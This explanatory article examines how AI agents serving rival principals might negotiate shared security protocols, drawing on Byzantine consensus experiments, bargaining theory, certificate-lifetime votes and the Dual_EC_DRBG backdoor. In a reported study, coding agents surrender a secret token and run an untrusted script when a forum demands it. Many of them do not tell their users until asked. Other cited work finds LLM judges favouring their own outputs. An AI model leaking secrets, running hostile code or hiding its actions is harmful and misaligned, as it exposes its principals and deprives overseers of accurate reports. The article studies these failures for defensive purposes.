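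The filter discards some honest proposals too, but every proposal that remains lies within the range of the honest ones. If a Byzantine proposal survives, the program has removed B proposals at or below it. At most B − 1 of those can be Byzantine, because the survivor is one of the B, so at least one honest agent proposed that value or a lower one. The same argument shows that at least one honest agent proposed that value or a higher one.

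The experiment used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a varying number of Byzantine agents that pushed towards the two ends of a range from 0 to 50. Without the filter, the honest agents often failed to agree even when N was well above 3B + 1. With it, they agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials run for each setting. In a separate test of ten trials per setting, two Byzantine agents cut success to 10 percent without the filter, while groups with the filter agreed every time. These rates aren't comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, because Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as a success, including one that no agent had started with.

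In practice, nobody knows how many members are Byzantine, but overestimating the number seems to do little harm. A filter set for six Byzantine agents worked in all ten trials with zero, two and four. When there were none, the filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 percent, so part of its benefit presumably comes from showing the model a narrower list of numbers.

The Byzantine agents didn't know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a Byzantine agent could evade it by staying inside the honest range. In the seven-agent example, if both Byzantine agents propose 6, the surviving numbers are 5, 5 and 6. If both propose 3, the survivors are 3, 4 and 5. By switching between 6 and 3, they could keep the honest agents' numbers changing without ever leaving the honest range. The classical algorithm copes with this because it follows the filter with a fixed averaging rule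 that brings the honest agents' numbers closer together. Anand and Pappas left that step to the language model, so the algorithm's guarantee no longer applies.

The filter also can't distinguish sabotage from an unusual preference. The five agents prefer waiting periods of 14, 7, 3, 2 and 0 days. A filter set for one Byzantine agent would discard A's 14 and E's 0, although both are sincere. Removing two from each end would leave only C's 3, the median.

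### Agreeing on a text

Written protocols can't be ranked from lowest to highest, so agents can't simply discard the extremes. One draft might require two reviewers and another a permission manifest, and neither is more extreme. The agents could filter each number separately, but the results may not work in combination. Suppose two agents propose a 14-day wait with no reviewers, and two others propose two reviewers with no wait. A fifth, malicious agent proposes no wait and no reviewers. The middle value is 0 for both, so the group adopts the malicious proposal, even though all four honest agents wanted some protection.

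Groups can also score whole texts. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers and others evaluate them. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which resists manipulation as long as most evaluators are honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a method in which the recipient of an answer judges how much to trust it, so a Byzantine agent can't gain influence by claiming to be certain. Both approaches suit questions on which honest agents would recognise a better answer, but honest evaluators who work for different principals may score the same security protocol very differently.

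Agents can write a precise text together when they share an interest in having one. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system in which agents write their own communication protocols. These protocols are message formats, not security procedures. In one demonstration, a Llama 3 booking agent repeatedly asked a GPT-4o weather agent for forecasts. To avoid both paying for a language model each time, they negotiated a format with fields such as place, date and temperature, and each wrote code to handle it. The negotiation and coding cost $0.043, about as much as two exchanges in ordinary language.

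Agora identifies each text by its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. Two agents can therefore check that they mean the same version, which would be just as useful for a security protocol. In a second demonstration, 100 agents shared such texts and handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 in ordinary language. But the agents had little to bargain over, because almost any clear format saved both sides money.

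### Conventions and stubborn minorities

Agents can also arrive at a common practice without discussing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and weren't told about the wider population.

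All four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nevertheless settled on a single letter across the population. Populations of up to 200 agents did the same. Agents reached agreement much more reliably than in the number game, perhaps because each agent only had to match one partner at a time, learned immediately whether it had succeeded, and didn't have to judge when the whole group had finished.

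When agents could choose only Q or M, whole populations favoured one letter, even though agents without any memory picked each about equally often. The bias developed in the first few encounters, because agents reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. A population of agents might also settle on a waiting period because of a quirk in their shared model, and testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal it.

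Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. With Llama 3 70B, 2 percent of the population, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions. With Llama 2 70B, overturning the stronger one took 67 percent. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the weaker convention even without such agents.

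An agent's persistence seems to have mattered more than its position in the network. In one version of the colour game, Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected agents a different preference from the other 31. The open models reached consensus in 26 of those games, always on the majority's colour. However, those five agents earned money by giving way, while the committed agents in the letter game never gave way. A company could program its agent to be just as unyielding about a waiting period. The other agents might resist for longer than they did over a letter, since changing a waiting period can leave their principals worse off.

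## How can a security proposal serve the agent that makes it?

An agent that refuses to compromise on a waiting period shows the others what it wants, but a written protocol can benefit its author less openly. A *self-serving proposal* is a proposed protocol whose terms give its proposer an advantage that the common purpose doesn't require. Other agents might still accept such a proposal, partly because it may well make a registry safer than no protocol would.

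### Five kinds of advantage

The most direct way to profit from a protocol is to require a service that the proposer sells. Suppose agent A drafts a rule that an approved auditor must review each release, and A's principal owns the only approved auditor. The five agents split the auditor's fee of 100 units a month equally. If the reviews cost the auditor 70, A's principal earns 30 and pays 20, so it gains 10 a month as well as the protection, while the other four each pay 20 for the same protection.

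Real terms of this kind can be hard to judge. In 2023 npm, which belongs to GitHub, introduced provenance records for packages that developers built on GitHub's own build service, and it later accepted GitLab's service too. Insisting on an outside build service makes sense for security, because an author who builds a package on a laptop can tamper with the record, but that doesn't explain why the service should be GitHub's. Still, a company will naturally start with the system it already runs, and npm left the records optional.

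A proposer can also gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A rule requiring a permission manifest for every skill could work this way. The SkillGuard reference manifests average 7.4 permissions per skill. At that rate, a publisher with 500 skills would have to declare about 3,700 permissions, and one with 10 skills about 74. If B's principal is the small publisher and D's is the large one, B has a reason unrelated to security to support manifests.

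An exemption lets the proposer avoid the rule altogether. B might propose a seven-day wait for all releases except urgent fixes, and let any publisher with its own security team decide which of its fixes are urgent. If only B's principal has such a team, its software reaches users immediately while everyone else's arrives a week later. Dependabot also exempts security updates, but it does so regardless of who published the fix.

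A threshold can favour the proposer even though it applies to everyone. Suppose a protocol lets agents install from a publisher only after 10,000 downloads and two years without an incident. A publisher that has already passed both marks loses nothing by proposing this rule, which would keep newcomers out for two years. The Moltbook agent that wanted to rely on transaction histories was in effect suggesting such a threshold.

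The last kind of advantage is a weakness that only the proposer knows about. A protocol might require agents to install only packages from an approved list at a certain web address. Every package on the list may be safe on the day of the vote, but whoever controls the address can add a malicious one the next day. Air Security's demonstration skill exploited the same gap between review and use. A weakness can also be in a standard's mathematics, as cryptographers suspected of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers.

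A hidden weakness differs from the other advantages because it undermines the security the protocol is supposed to provide. An overpriced auditor, by contrast, may still examine every release carefully. If the proposer can bypass the protocol whenever it likes, the other agents may be worse off than without one, since they have probably stopped taking other precautions.

### Telling self-interest from an honest difference in risk

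A preference for strict rules isn't suspicious in itself. A's principal would lose a great deal in an attack, so a 14-day wait may be right for its level of risk, while E's test machine needs no wait. Each agent would sincerely consider the other's proposal unreasonable.

One way to tell whether a proposed term is self-serving is to look for an alternative that protects everyone as well as the original, burdens the others no more, and doesn't give the proposer its special advantage. If one exists, the original term is self-serving according to the definition, whatever the proposer intended.

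| Proposed term | Alternative to compare it with |
|---|---|
| A's auditor reviews every release | Any auditor that passes the same examination may do it |
| Publishers write a manifest for every skill | The same manifests, with all members sharing the cost |
| Publishers with a security team decide which of their fixes are urgent | An outside reviewer decides for every publisher |
| Publishers qualify after 10,000 downloads and two years | Publishers qualify after a review of their code |
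| Agents follow a list at the proposer's web address | Agents follow a fixed copy of the list, and vote on changes |

The proposer's reaction to the alternative can also help show its motive. If A wants the review for its protection, it should be willing to accept another competent auditor at the same price. If it refuses, it should explain why to the others, and it may have a good reason, such as the other auditor never having examined skills before. But an agent that knows about this test could accept the alternative publicly and then find reasons to delay it.

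If A proposes a 14-day waiting period, the other agents can ask why everyone must follow it, since A could wait 14 days on its own machines. A's argument has to rest on harm that reaches it through others, such as an attacker using a stolen publishing token to alter a package A uses. That risk is real, but it may justify a shorter wait. If A's principal also sells early access to reviewed releases, that may be another reason A wants the long wait. The agents could ask whether A would still want it if someone else ran that service without a profit.

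The test is hard to apply because somebody has to judge whether two terms protect equally well, and the proposer often knows the most about the subject. When Moltbook members suggested Rufio and eudaemon_0 as founding auditors, there may not have been any other agents with a comparable record. The suggestion could have passed the test in January and failed it a few months later, once other competent auditors were available, so an advantage that the common purpose requires at first doesn't have to be permanent.

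Hidden weaknesses are harder to catch because the other agents can't compare protections they don't know are missing. They can still ask the proposer to justify every choice that looks arbitrary, such as a particular web address, key or constant. If any other value would work as well, there is no security reason for the proposer to be the one who picks it.

The test applies to a proposal's terms rather than the proposer's motives. Whether a language model suggests an auditor its principal owns because the name appears in its instructions or because it learned the name in training, the disadvantage to the other agents is the same.

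### What a take-it-or-leave-it offer can achieve

A proposer can benefit even from a protocol without any special terms if it controls which options the others may vote on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this power over public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their analysis, an official body may put a single budget to the voters, and spending falls back to a fixed level if they reject it. The body only has to propose a budget that a majority likes at least as much as the fallback, even if most voters would prefer a different one.

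Suppose the five agents currently have no waiting period, and A may make one offer, which the others can accept or reject by majority vote. C is decisive because two agents want a longer period than C does and two want a shorter one. C's ideal is 3 days, so the current period of 0 days is 3 days too short for it. A period of 6 days is 3 days too long, which C dislikes exactly as much. A can therefore propose 6 days and win:

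| Agent | Preferred period | Distance from 0 days | Distance from 6 days | Vote on 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes, though indifferent |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| E | 0 | 0 | 6 | No |

If the agents could freely propose amendments, they would tend towards 3 days, because a majority prefers 3 to any other period. A therefore gains 3 extra days by controlling the offer, and C gains nothing from the agreement.

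In general, if the fallback is q days and the decisive voter's ideal is m days, with q below m, the decisive voter will accept anything up to 2m − q days. A proposer who wants a long period asks for 2m − q days, or for its own ideal if that is lower. B would also propose 6 days, since it can't get its ideal of 7. D would propose 2 days, which would pass with everyone's support except E's. E would leave things as they are.

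Under the formula, A can get more when the fallback is lower or C's ideal is higher. With a fallback of 1 day instead of 0, A could get only 5 days, and with a fallback of 3 days it could get no more than 3. If news of an attack raised C's ideal from 3 days to 5, A could ask for 10 with a fallback of 0, so each day added to C's ideal lets A ask for two more. An agent that both publicises a threat and proposes the remedy therefore has a reason to exaggerate the threat, even if it is real.

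The result of 6 days assumes that the agents are voting on a single number and that each dislikes a period more the further it is from its ideal. It also assumes that C minds an extra day exactly as much as a missing one. If C minds delay more, A will get less than 6. Finally, it assumes that C votes for the offer when indifferent. Otherwise A would offer very slightly less.

The model also assumes that A makes only one offer, that nobody else can propose anything, and that the fallback takes effect after a rejection. If A can make a second offer, C may do better by rejecting the first, because C knows that A would prefer even 4 days to none. Side payments could also change the result, since D and E together might pay C to vote no.

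The last major assumption is that A knows the others' preferences. Suppose A thinks C's ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 5 days. An offer of 6 would pass in either case and leave A 8 days from its ideal. An offer of 10 would pass only half the time, so A would end up either 4 or 14 days from its ideal, an average of 9. If each day away from its ideal matters equally to A, it will make the safer offer.

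C can exploit this uncertainty. If it convinces A that it wants less than 2 days, A will think D is the decisive voter. D accepts at most 4 days, so A offers 4, which is closer to C's true ideal than 6. Designers of a voting rule therefore can't count on honest reports, even from an agent as moderate as C.

Agents in a discussion thread don't have A's power, because anyone can reply with a different draft. A registry operator comes closer, because it can announce one waiting period for all users, who then have to accept it or install their software from somewhere else.

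### How a proposer divides a gain

The proposer's advantage can be larger when agents also have to divide something between them. Suppose an insurer offers the five principals a joint rebate of 100 units a month if their agents adopt a common protocol, which must specify how much each principal gets. Every agent wants more for its own principal, so there is no middle position that a majority prefers to all others.

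Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modelled such decisions in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division, and everyone votes on it without amendments. If a majority accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise a proposer is again chosen at random, possibly the same member, and the process repeats.

The proposer's best offer depends on what each agent can expect if the group rejects it. All five agents are equally likely to propose next, and there is no discounting, so a unit next round is worth as much as a unit now. By symmetry, each agent can expect an average of 100/5 = 20 units after a rejection, so it will vote for any proposal that gives it at least 20.

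A needs three votes and already has its own, so it offers 20 each to two other agents, offers nothing to the remaining two, and keeps 60. This behaviour is consistent with each agent expecting 20. In any round, an agent has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 60, which is worth 12 on average. It also has a four-in-five chance of not proposing, and then a one-in-two chance of getting 20, which adds 8 for a total of 20.

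| Role | Number of agents | Units each |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 60 |
| Agents whose votes it buys | 2 | 20 |
| Agents it leaves out | 2 | 0 |

The proposer keeps even more when the agents are impatient. If a unit in the next round is worth only 0.8 of a unit now, continuing is worth 16 to each agent, so the proposer can win two votes by giving away 32 and keep 68. A group that feels it must adopt a protocol today therefore gives more power to whoever writes the first draft. Under a unanimity rule with no discounting, the proposer would have to give 20 to each of the other four agents and would keep only 20.

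The calculation assumes that the agents can divide a fixed gain in any way and that they decide by majority vote without amendments. It also assumes that they are equally likely to propose, are equally patient, and care only about their own shares. They vote yes when an offer exactly matches what they expect from continuing to bargain. Nobody receives anything until they agree, and each agent knows all of this about the others.

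It also assumes that agents don't condition their behaviour on earlier rounds. Baron and Ferejohn showed that without this assumption, almost any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five sufficiently patient members. The agents could, for example, divide the rebate equally and shut out anyone who proposed something else. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember one another might do this, but it would be difficult for agents that forget each visit. The Moltbook agent that Dube and colleagues inspected mostly forgot each visit.

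Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in an experimental paper also called *Bargaining in Legislatures*, found that human proposers got larger shares than the members whose votes they needed, but by much less than the model predicts. It isn't clear that language-model agents would be equally restrained. Their training includes a lot of human writing about fairness, but their principals may instruct them to get the best terms possible.

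### Language models as lawmakers

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) provides some evidence on how models treat their own proposals. The experiment gave agents a legal problem about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a legal rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agents saw all earlier proposals, votes and scores. An agent received 10 points if its proposal won.

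The ten models were all open and included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. In mixed groups, each of ten agents ran on a different model. The share of rounds in which an agent in these groups voted for its own proposal ranged from 0.03 for Gemma 3 to 0.44 for Llama 3. In groups of five copies of one model, the share reached 0.87 for Llama 2 and 0.74 for Qwen3. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models reduces agents' support for their own proposals.

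The groups differed in size, though, so part of the overall contrast would have appeared even with random votes. An agent that votes at random picks itself 10 percent of the time in a mixed group of ten and 20 percent of the time in a single-model group of five. Llama 2's rate of 0.87 is still far above chance, while Gemma 3's rate in the mixed groups was below it.

The difference in group size affects other results too. Voting links were more than twice as dense in the single-model groups (0.25 against 0.11), which Hota and Jokinen interpret as a sign of denser endorsement. But group size alone produces these values when each member casts one vote, because the votes then make up 1/4 of the possible links between members in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten. The first proposer's advantage also looks larger among identical models, with success rates of 0.25 against 0.12, but each rate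 is only slightly above chance, which is 0.20 in a group of five and 0.10 in a group of ten.

The scoring also rewarded agents for voting for their own proposals. If a round ended in a tie, or if all agents voted for themselves, each apparently received 5 points. If everyone in a group of five votes for themselves, an agent that switches its vote to another proposal makes that proposal win and loses its own 5 points, so voting for oneself is an equilibrium. Agents also score more on average this way than by agreeing on a winner, whose 10 points average 2 per agent in a group of five and 1 in a group of ten.

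Under these rules, an agent that voted for itself may simply have understood the scoring. The low rates of self-voting in the mixed groups are harder to explain. The agents may have thought other proposals were better, or training may have made them reluctant to vote for their own. Mixed groups chose a clear winner in 90 of 120 rounds, although deadlock would have earned their members more points on average.

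Voting for its own proposal didn't guarantee that a model would win either. In the mixed groups, Llama 3 voted for itself most often and Gemma 3 least often, yet each won only one round out of 120. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, whereas each model would have won 9 if the 90 decided rounds had been split equally. A principal with a more persuasive model might therefore get its terms adopted more often. But Hota and Jokinen didn't check whether the proposals differed or merely rephrased one another, so an agent may sometimes have voted for its own idea in another agent's words.

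The agents' stated reasons would not help much in detecting a self-serving rule. In the mixed groups, roughly 40 to 60 percent of the proposals and justifications appealed mainly to fairness or justice, and another 15 to 25 percent to legality. Arguments from costs and benefits were rare. An agent that proposes its principal's auditor can easily call the arrangement fair, so the other agents learn more by checking who receives the fee.

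NomicLaw measures whether agents support the rules they wrote, not whether they write rules that benefit themselves. The agents had no interests apart from the points, so no rule could have given its author a customer, an exemption or a weaker competitor. The single-model results also come from one run for each model and problem, so Hota and Jokinen present them only as descriptive.

### Models that prefer their own writing

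A language-model agent might favour its own draft even when no points are at stake. Developers often use models to judge other models' answers, and researchers have tested these judges for *self-preference*, a tendency to score their own output higher than it deserves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found this tendency when models judged summaries of news articles. When they trained models to recognise their own summaries more reliably, self-preference grew along with recognition.

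A model judging answers may prefer its own because it is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to account for such differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than those ratings justified, and they also favoured answers by other models from the same developer. If this bias extends to security protocols, a draft would have an advantage whenever many of the voting agents ran on its author's model family.

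Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested LLM judges on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. This happened less when the judge reasoned at length before deciding. A security protocol can't be checked against a correct answer, so other agents can't easily tell whether a strong model is right to prefer its own draft.

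Human authors may face a similar disadvantage. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by humans or by language models. The models tended to choose items described by a language model. A principal that writes its own draft might therefore lose votes to a worse protocol written in prose more familiar to the voting agents.

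These studies mostly tested models that are now old, on short answers rather than protocols, and newer models may behave differently. If self-preference works through style, it also can't explain the high self-vote rates among identical models in NomicLaw, because their proposals all have much the same style. Self-preference doesn't necessarily benefit the principal either, since an agent might insist on its own wording for a rule that favours somebody else.

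### Agents that accept harmful terms

Self-serving terms succeed only if others agree to them. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested a blunt offer of this kind. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while protecting a secret token. They could find the solution on a forum with 24 other agents, but the forum first required them to hand over the token and run a setup script.

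These conditions combine two of the advantages described above. The forum presents the token as a requirement for joining, although nobody needs it to share a solution, and the script lets its author run hidden code on the newcomer's machine. A forum could provide the same help without either condition, so both count as self-serving under the test.

Agents gave up the token in 15 percent of 181 runs and ran the script in 24 percent, compared with 2 percent and 0 percent on an ordinary forum. The agents had explicit instructions that the token was secret, so the leaks weren't due to a missing rule. But if nobody on the ordinary forum demanded that agents share the token or run the script, the difference mostly reflects those demands rather than the presence of a crowd.

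The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those agents, 34 percent ran the script, compared with 19 percent of the agents that weren't threatened. This resembles the effect of impatience in Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which members who lose more by waiting settle for less. An agent that can't finish its task without the group may accept terms that its principal would reject.

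GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheaper, accounted for many of the leaks. Price may have little to do with this difference, since developers also trained the models differently. But if principals choose different models to save money, a group's members will probably differ in how easily a bad offer persuades them, and a proposer that needs only a majority can focus on the most compliant ones.

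Agents seldom volunteered what they had done, but they usually admitted it when asked. Of the 43 agents that surrendered the token, 8 told their users unprompted, and all 43 acknowledged it when asked directly. Agents volunteered 15 of 117 script executions and admitted 109 when questioned. These totals must include runs outside the 181, because 15 and 24 percent of 181 are only about 27 and 43. A user whose agent has negotiated a protocol would be wise to ask it exactly what it gave away.

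Another team's simulation also suggests that agents guard secrets less well when they socialise. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) had thousands of agents interact for a simulated month on a site modelled on Moltbook. The agents committed more privacy violations in extended social exchanges than in single question-and-answer tests. A principal that tests its agent with one suspicious request may therefore underestimate what the agent will concede after a long negotiation.

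## How do rival human organisations agree on security rules?

There is little record of AI agents bargaining over security rules that cost their principals money, but companies have bargained over such rules for decades. One of the companies' longest disputes closely resembles the five agents' disagreement about a waiting period. In both, everyone had to accept the same number of days, and the two sides wanted very different numbers.

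### One lifetime for every certificate

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site really belongs to the bank. The evidence is a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate issuer confirms, with a digital signature, that a particular key belongs to a particular web address. Each browser maker keeps a list of issuers it trusts and sets conditions for staying on it. If a site's certificate comes from an issuer that isn't on the list, the browser shows a warning.

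A certificate can become wrong before it expires. Someone who sells a web address, for example, may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner. Shorter lifetimes limit this risk, but website owners then have to renew more often. Those owners are the issuers' customers, so they complain to the issuers, while browser makers can demand shorter lifetimes with little inconvenience to themselves.

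Certificate issuers and browser makers both belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which sets common rules for certificates. Under its *Bylaws*, issuers vote in one class and makers of browsers and similar software vote in another. A proposal needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and at least half plus one of the votes in the other class. Abstentions don't count, but more than half of the active members have to take part. Issuers far outnumber browser makers, so if everyone voted in a single class, issuers could adopt rules that no browser maker wanted.

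The Forum's records of *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), *Ballot SC031* (2020) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) show how the dispute developed:

| Year | Longest lifetime under the proposal | Issuers for and against | Browser class for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 13 months | 11 to 20, with 2 abstaining | 7 to 0 | Failed |
| 2020 | 398 days, a limit Apple had already announced | 15 to 4, with 1 abstaining | 5 to 0, with 1 abstaining | Passed |
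| 2025 | 47 days from March 2029 | 25 to 0, with 5 abstaining | 4 to 0 | Passed |

In 2019 the limit on certificate lifetimes was 825 days. A proposal to cut it needed 21 of the 31 counted issuer votes but got 11. Support had grown since 2017, when only one of 25 issuers backed a limit of about a year, according to Helme in *Ballot SC22*. Entrust, an issuer that voted no, objected that nobody had provided a comprehensive security analysis. Its representative also cited a poll in which 81 percent of responding DigiCert customers opposed the change (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*). Of those customers, 70 percent used no automation to replace certificates, so halving the lifetime would have roughly doubled their manual work.

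Apple then introduced the same limit without a vote. In February 2020 it announced that its products would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, starting in September. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root certificate of an issuer that broke the limit, which would affect everything else the issuer had sold. In *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, Coclin (2020) wrote on behalf of DigiCert that Apple had acted "unilaterally" after the Forum voted the idea down.

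Apple didn't break any Forum rule, because the bylaws give the Forum no regulatory power over its members. Apple also didn't need the other browser makers to agree, because hardly any website owner would buy a certificate that fails on every iPhone. A limit in one major browser therefore effectively applies to all issuers. Google and Mozilla soon adopted Apple's limit too.

In July 2020 the Forum wrote the limit into its own rules. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight didn't vote. The seven may not have changed their minds about lifetimes, because the ballot combined the limit with many other requirements that browser makers had already set, and rejecting it wouldn't have removed any of them. In *VOTING BEGINS*, Zacharopoulos (2020) voted yes for the Greek issuer HARICA but called the limit controversial. Cisco, which votes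 in the browser class, supported the limit but abstained. Its representative, Purvis (2020), expressed concern in *VOTING BEGINS* about the precedent of adopting something the Forum had previously rejected.

### Did the issuers agree in 2025?

The 2025 vote looks much more like an agreement. Apple proposed the ballot, and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. No issuer voted against the ballot, and at least six issuers that had rejected a 13-month limit in 2019 accepted the 47-day limit.

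But the issuers knew what could happen if they refused. In March 2023 Google proposed a 90-day limit in the Chrome Root Program's roadmap, *Moving Forward, Together*, which explains that Google might make some changes through Chrome's own policy alone. Dark Reading's *Google Proposes Reducing TLS Cert Lifespan to 90 Days* pointed out that Google could force the change on the industry this way. In Sectigo's podcast *Root Causes 486* (2025), the company's Tim Callan recalls that many people were worried about a repeat of 2020. He also praises the Forum for reaching a result without outside force. No government forced the result, but some of the Forum's own members had the power to do so.

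The take-it-or-leave-it model helps explain the change in votes. An issuer that voted no in 2019 could hope to keep the 825-day limit. By 2025 it had reason to expect that browser makers would impose a shorter limit anyway, on their own schedule. An issuer that preferred 398 days to 47 might still prefer a gradual reduction to 47 days over an unpredictable one. The two-thirds rule gave issuers a formal veto, but it protected them only while no major browser maker was willing to act alone.

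Issuers still had some influence. According to Callan, the biggest concession was an extra year before the final step, which Apple added because people doubted the whole industry would be ready. Google had also responded to issuers' feedback on another rule, raising its proposed limit on how long Chrome would trust an issuer's root certificate from 7 years to 15. Browser makers evidently wanted to avoid breaking large numbers of websites, and issuers know more about what their customers can manage.

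Some issuers may also have decided that shorter certificate lifetimes would help their business, since they sell software that automates renewals. The vote counts don't show whether issuers were moved by this or by fear of a unilateral limit. Issuers probably stopped blocking the change because of that threat, and the schedule came out of bargaining. Website owners, who have to renew the certificates, had no vote in any of these ballots.

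There is some evidence that issuers follow the new rule. SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* reports that, since 11 March 2026, the company has only issued certificates valid for 198 days or less. Breaches would be easy to catch because every certificate contains its start and end dates, which a browser can check automatically.

### A constant that nobody explained

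Everyone who votes on a certificate's lifetime can see what is being proposed, but the random-number method Dual_EC_DRBG contained a choice whose consequences only its designer could know. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The US standards agency NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG in a 2006 standard alongside three other methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had helped to develop Dual_EC_DRBG.

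The method uses an elliptic curve, which here means a set of points that a computer can add by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, then replaces s with the horizontal coordinate of sP.

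An observer who sees the output shouldn't be able to work out sP from sQ. But the designer could do so by choosing the points so that P = dQ and keeping d secret. For example, if d is 7 and s is 5, the designer can multiply 5Q by 7 to get 35Q, which equals 5P. That reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output.

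The standard didn't explain where Q came from, and it advised users to keep to the printed points to avoid weak ones. Nobody but the designer could prove that a secret d existed, because finding it would mean solving the problem the method's security relied on. The designer could have removed the suspicion by showing how it had chosen Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, without accusing anyone of having used it. Others had understood the idea earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces suspicious changes to the standard, as well as the patents connected with it. It also points out that engineers had little reason to choose the method, because it was much slower than its alternatives and its output was less random.

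Even so, the method stayed in the standard for years. It was only one of four options, and many cryptographers may have assumed that nobody would use it. But Threatpost reports that the security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a library used in many encryption products. Developers who accepted the default could use the method without knowing it.

In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had sabotaged the method. NIST then advised against using it. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) notes that NIST took more than six months to remove the method from the draft of a revised standard. The removal became final in 2015, about eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's presentation, so noticing a suspicious term did little good until people had reason to believe that someone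 had exploited it.

The designer of a secret weakness may also lose control of it. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different value for the constant Q. Checkoway and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that someone had replaced Q in Juniper's code in 2012. Whoever made the change could have decrypted customers' traffic without the NSA's secret.

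### Letting rivals attack the proposals

NIST has chosen several other cryptographic standards through open competitions. For AES, now the most widely used method of encrypting data, it accepted 15 designs in 1998 and picked one by two Belgian researchers in 2000. The contest for SHA-3, a method for computing hashes, attracted 64 entries and ended in 2012. Another contest, for cryptography that can resist attacks by future quantum computers, began in 2016 and led to the first three standards in 2024.

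Competitors have a reason to look for faults that designers would overlook in their own work or prefer not to mention. Deutsche Telekom entered a cipher called Magenta in the AES contest. At the conference where its designers presented it, a group that included designers of two rival entries found a way to attack it.

The quantum-resistant contest produced a similar exchange between the designers of two digital signature methods, LUOV and Rainbow. Jintai Ding, who had helped design Rainbow, was among the researchers who broke LUOV. Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, later published an attack on Rainbow in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). Both men had an obvious interest in the result, but other cryptographers could check their attacks without trusting them.

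These contests also limit what an entrant can gain. NIST judges the entries but doesn't submit one, and for AES it required entrants to make their design royalty-free if it won. Winners still gain reputation and perhaps consulting work. But designers have less reason to add features that benefit themselves when they can't charge users for the design and competitors are examining it closely.

A contest misses any fault that nobody discovers in time. In July 2022, NIST moved a method called SIKE, which had looked safe in public research, to another round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that it could be broken in about an hour on a single processor core.

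The judge also keeps considerable power. After choosing the winner of the SHA-3 contest, NIST proposed lowering some of the winner's security levels to make it faster. The designers defended the change, but NIST dropped it after other cryptographers objected. The change had a reasonable technical explanation, but it looked suspicious so soon after the Dual_EC_DRBG revelations.

As another precaution, designers can derive constants by a published procedure, such as running the digits of pi through a standard hash function. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and because pi has no connection with the cipher, it seems the designer couldn't have planted a weakness.

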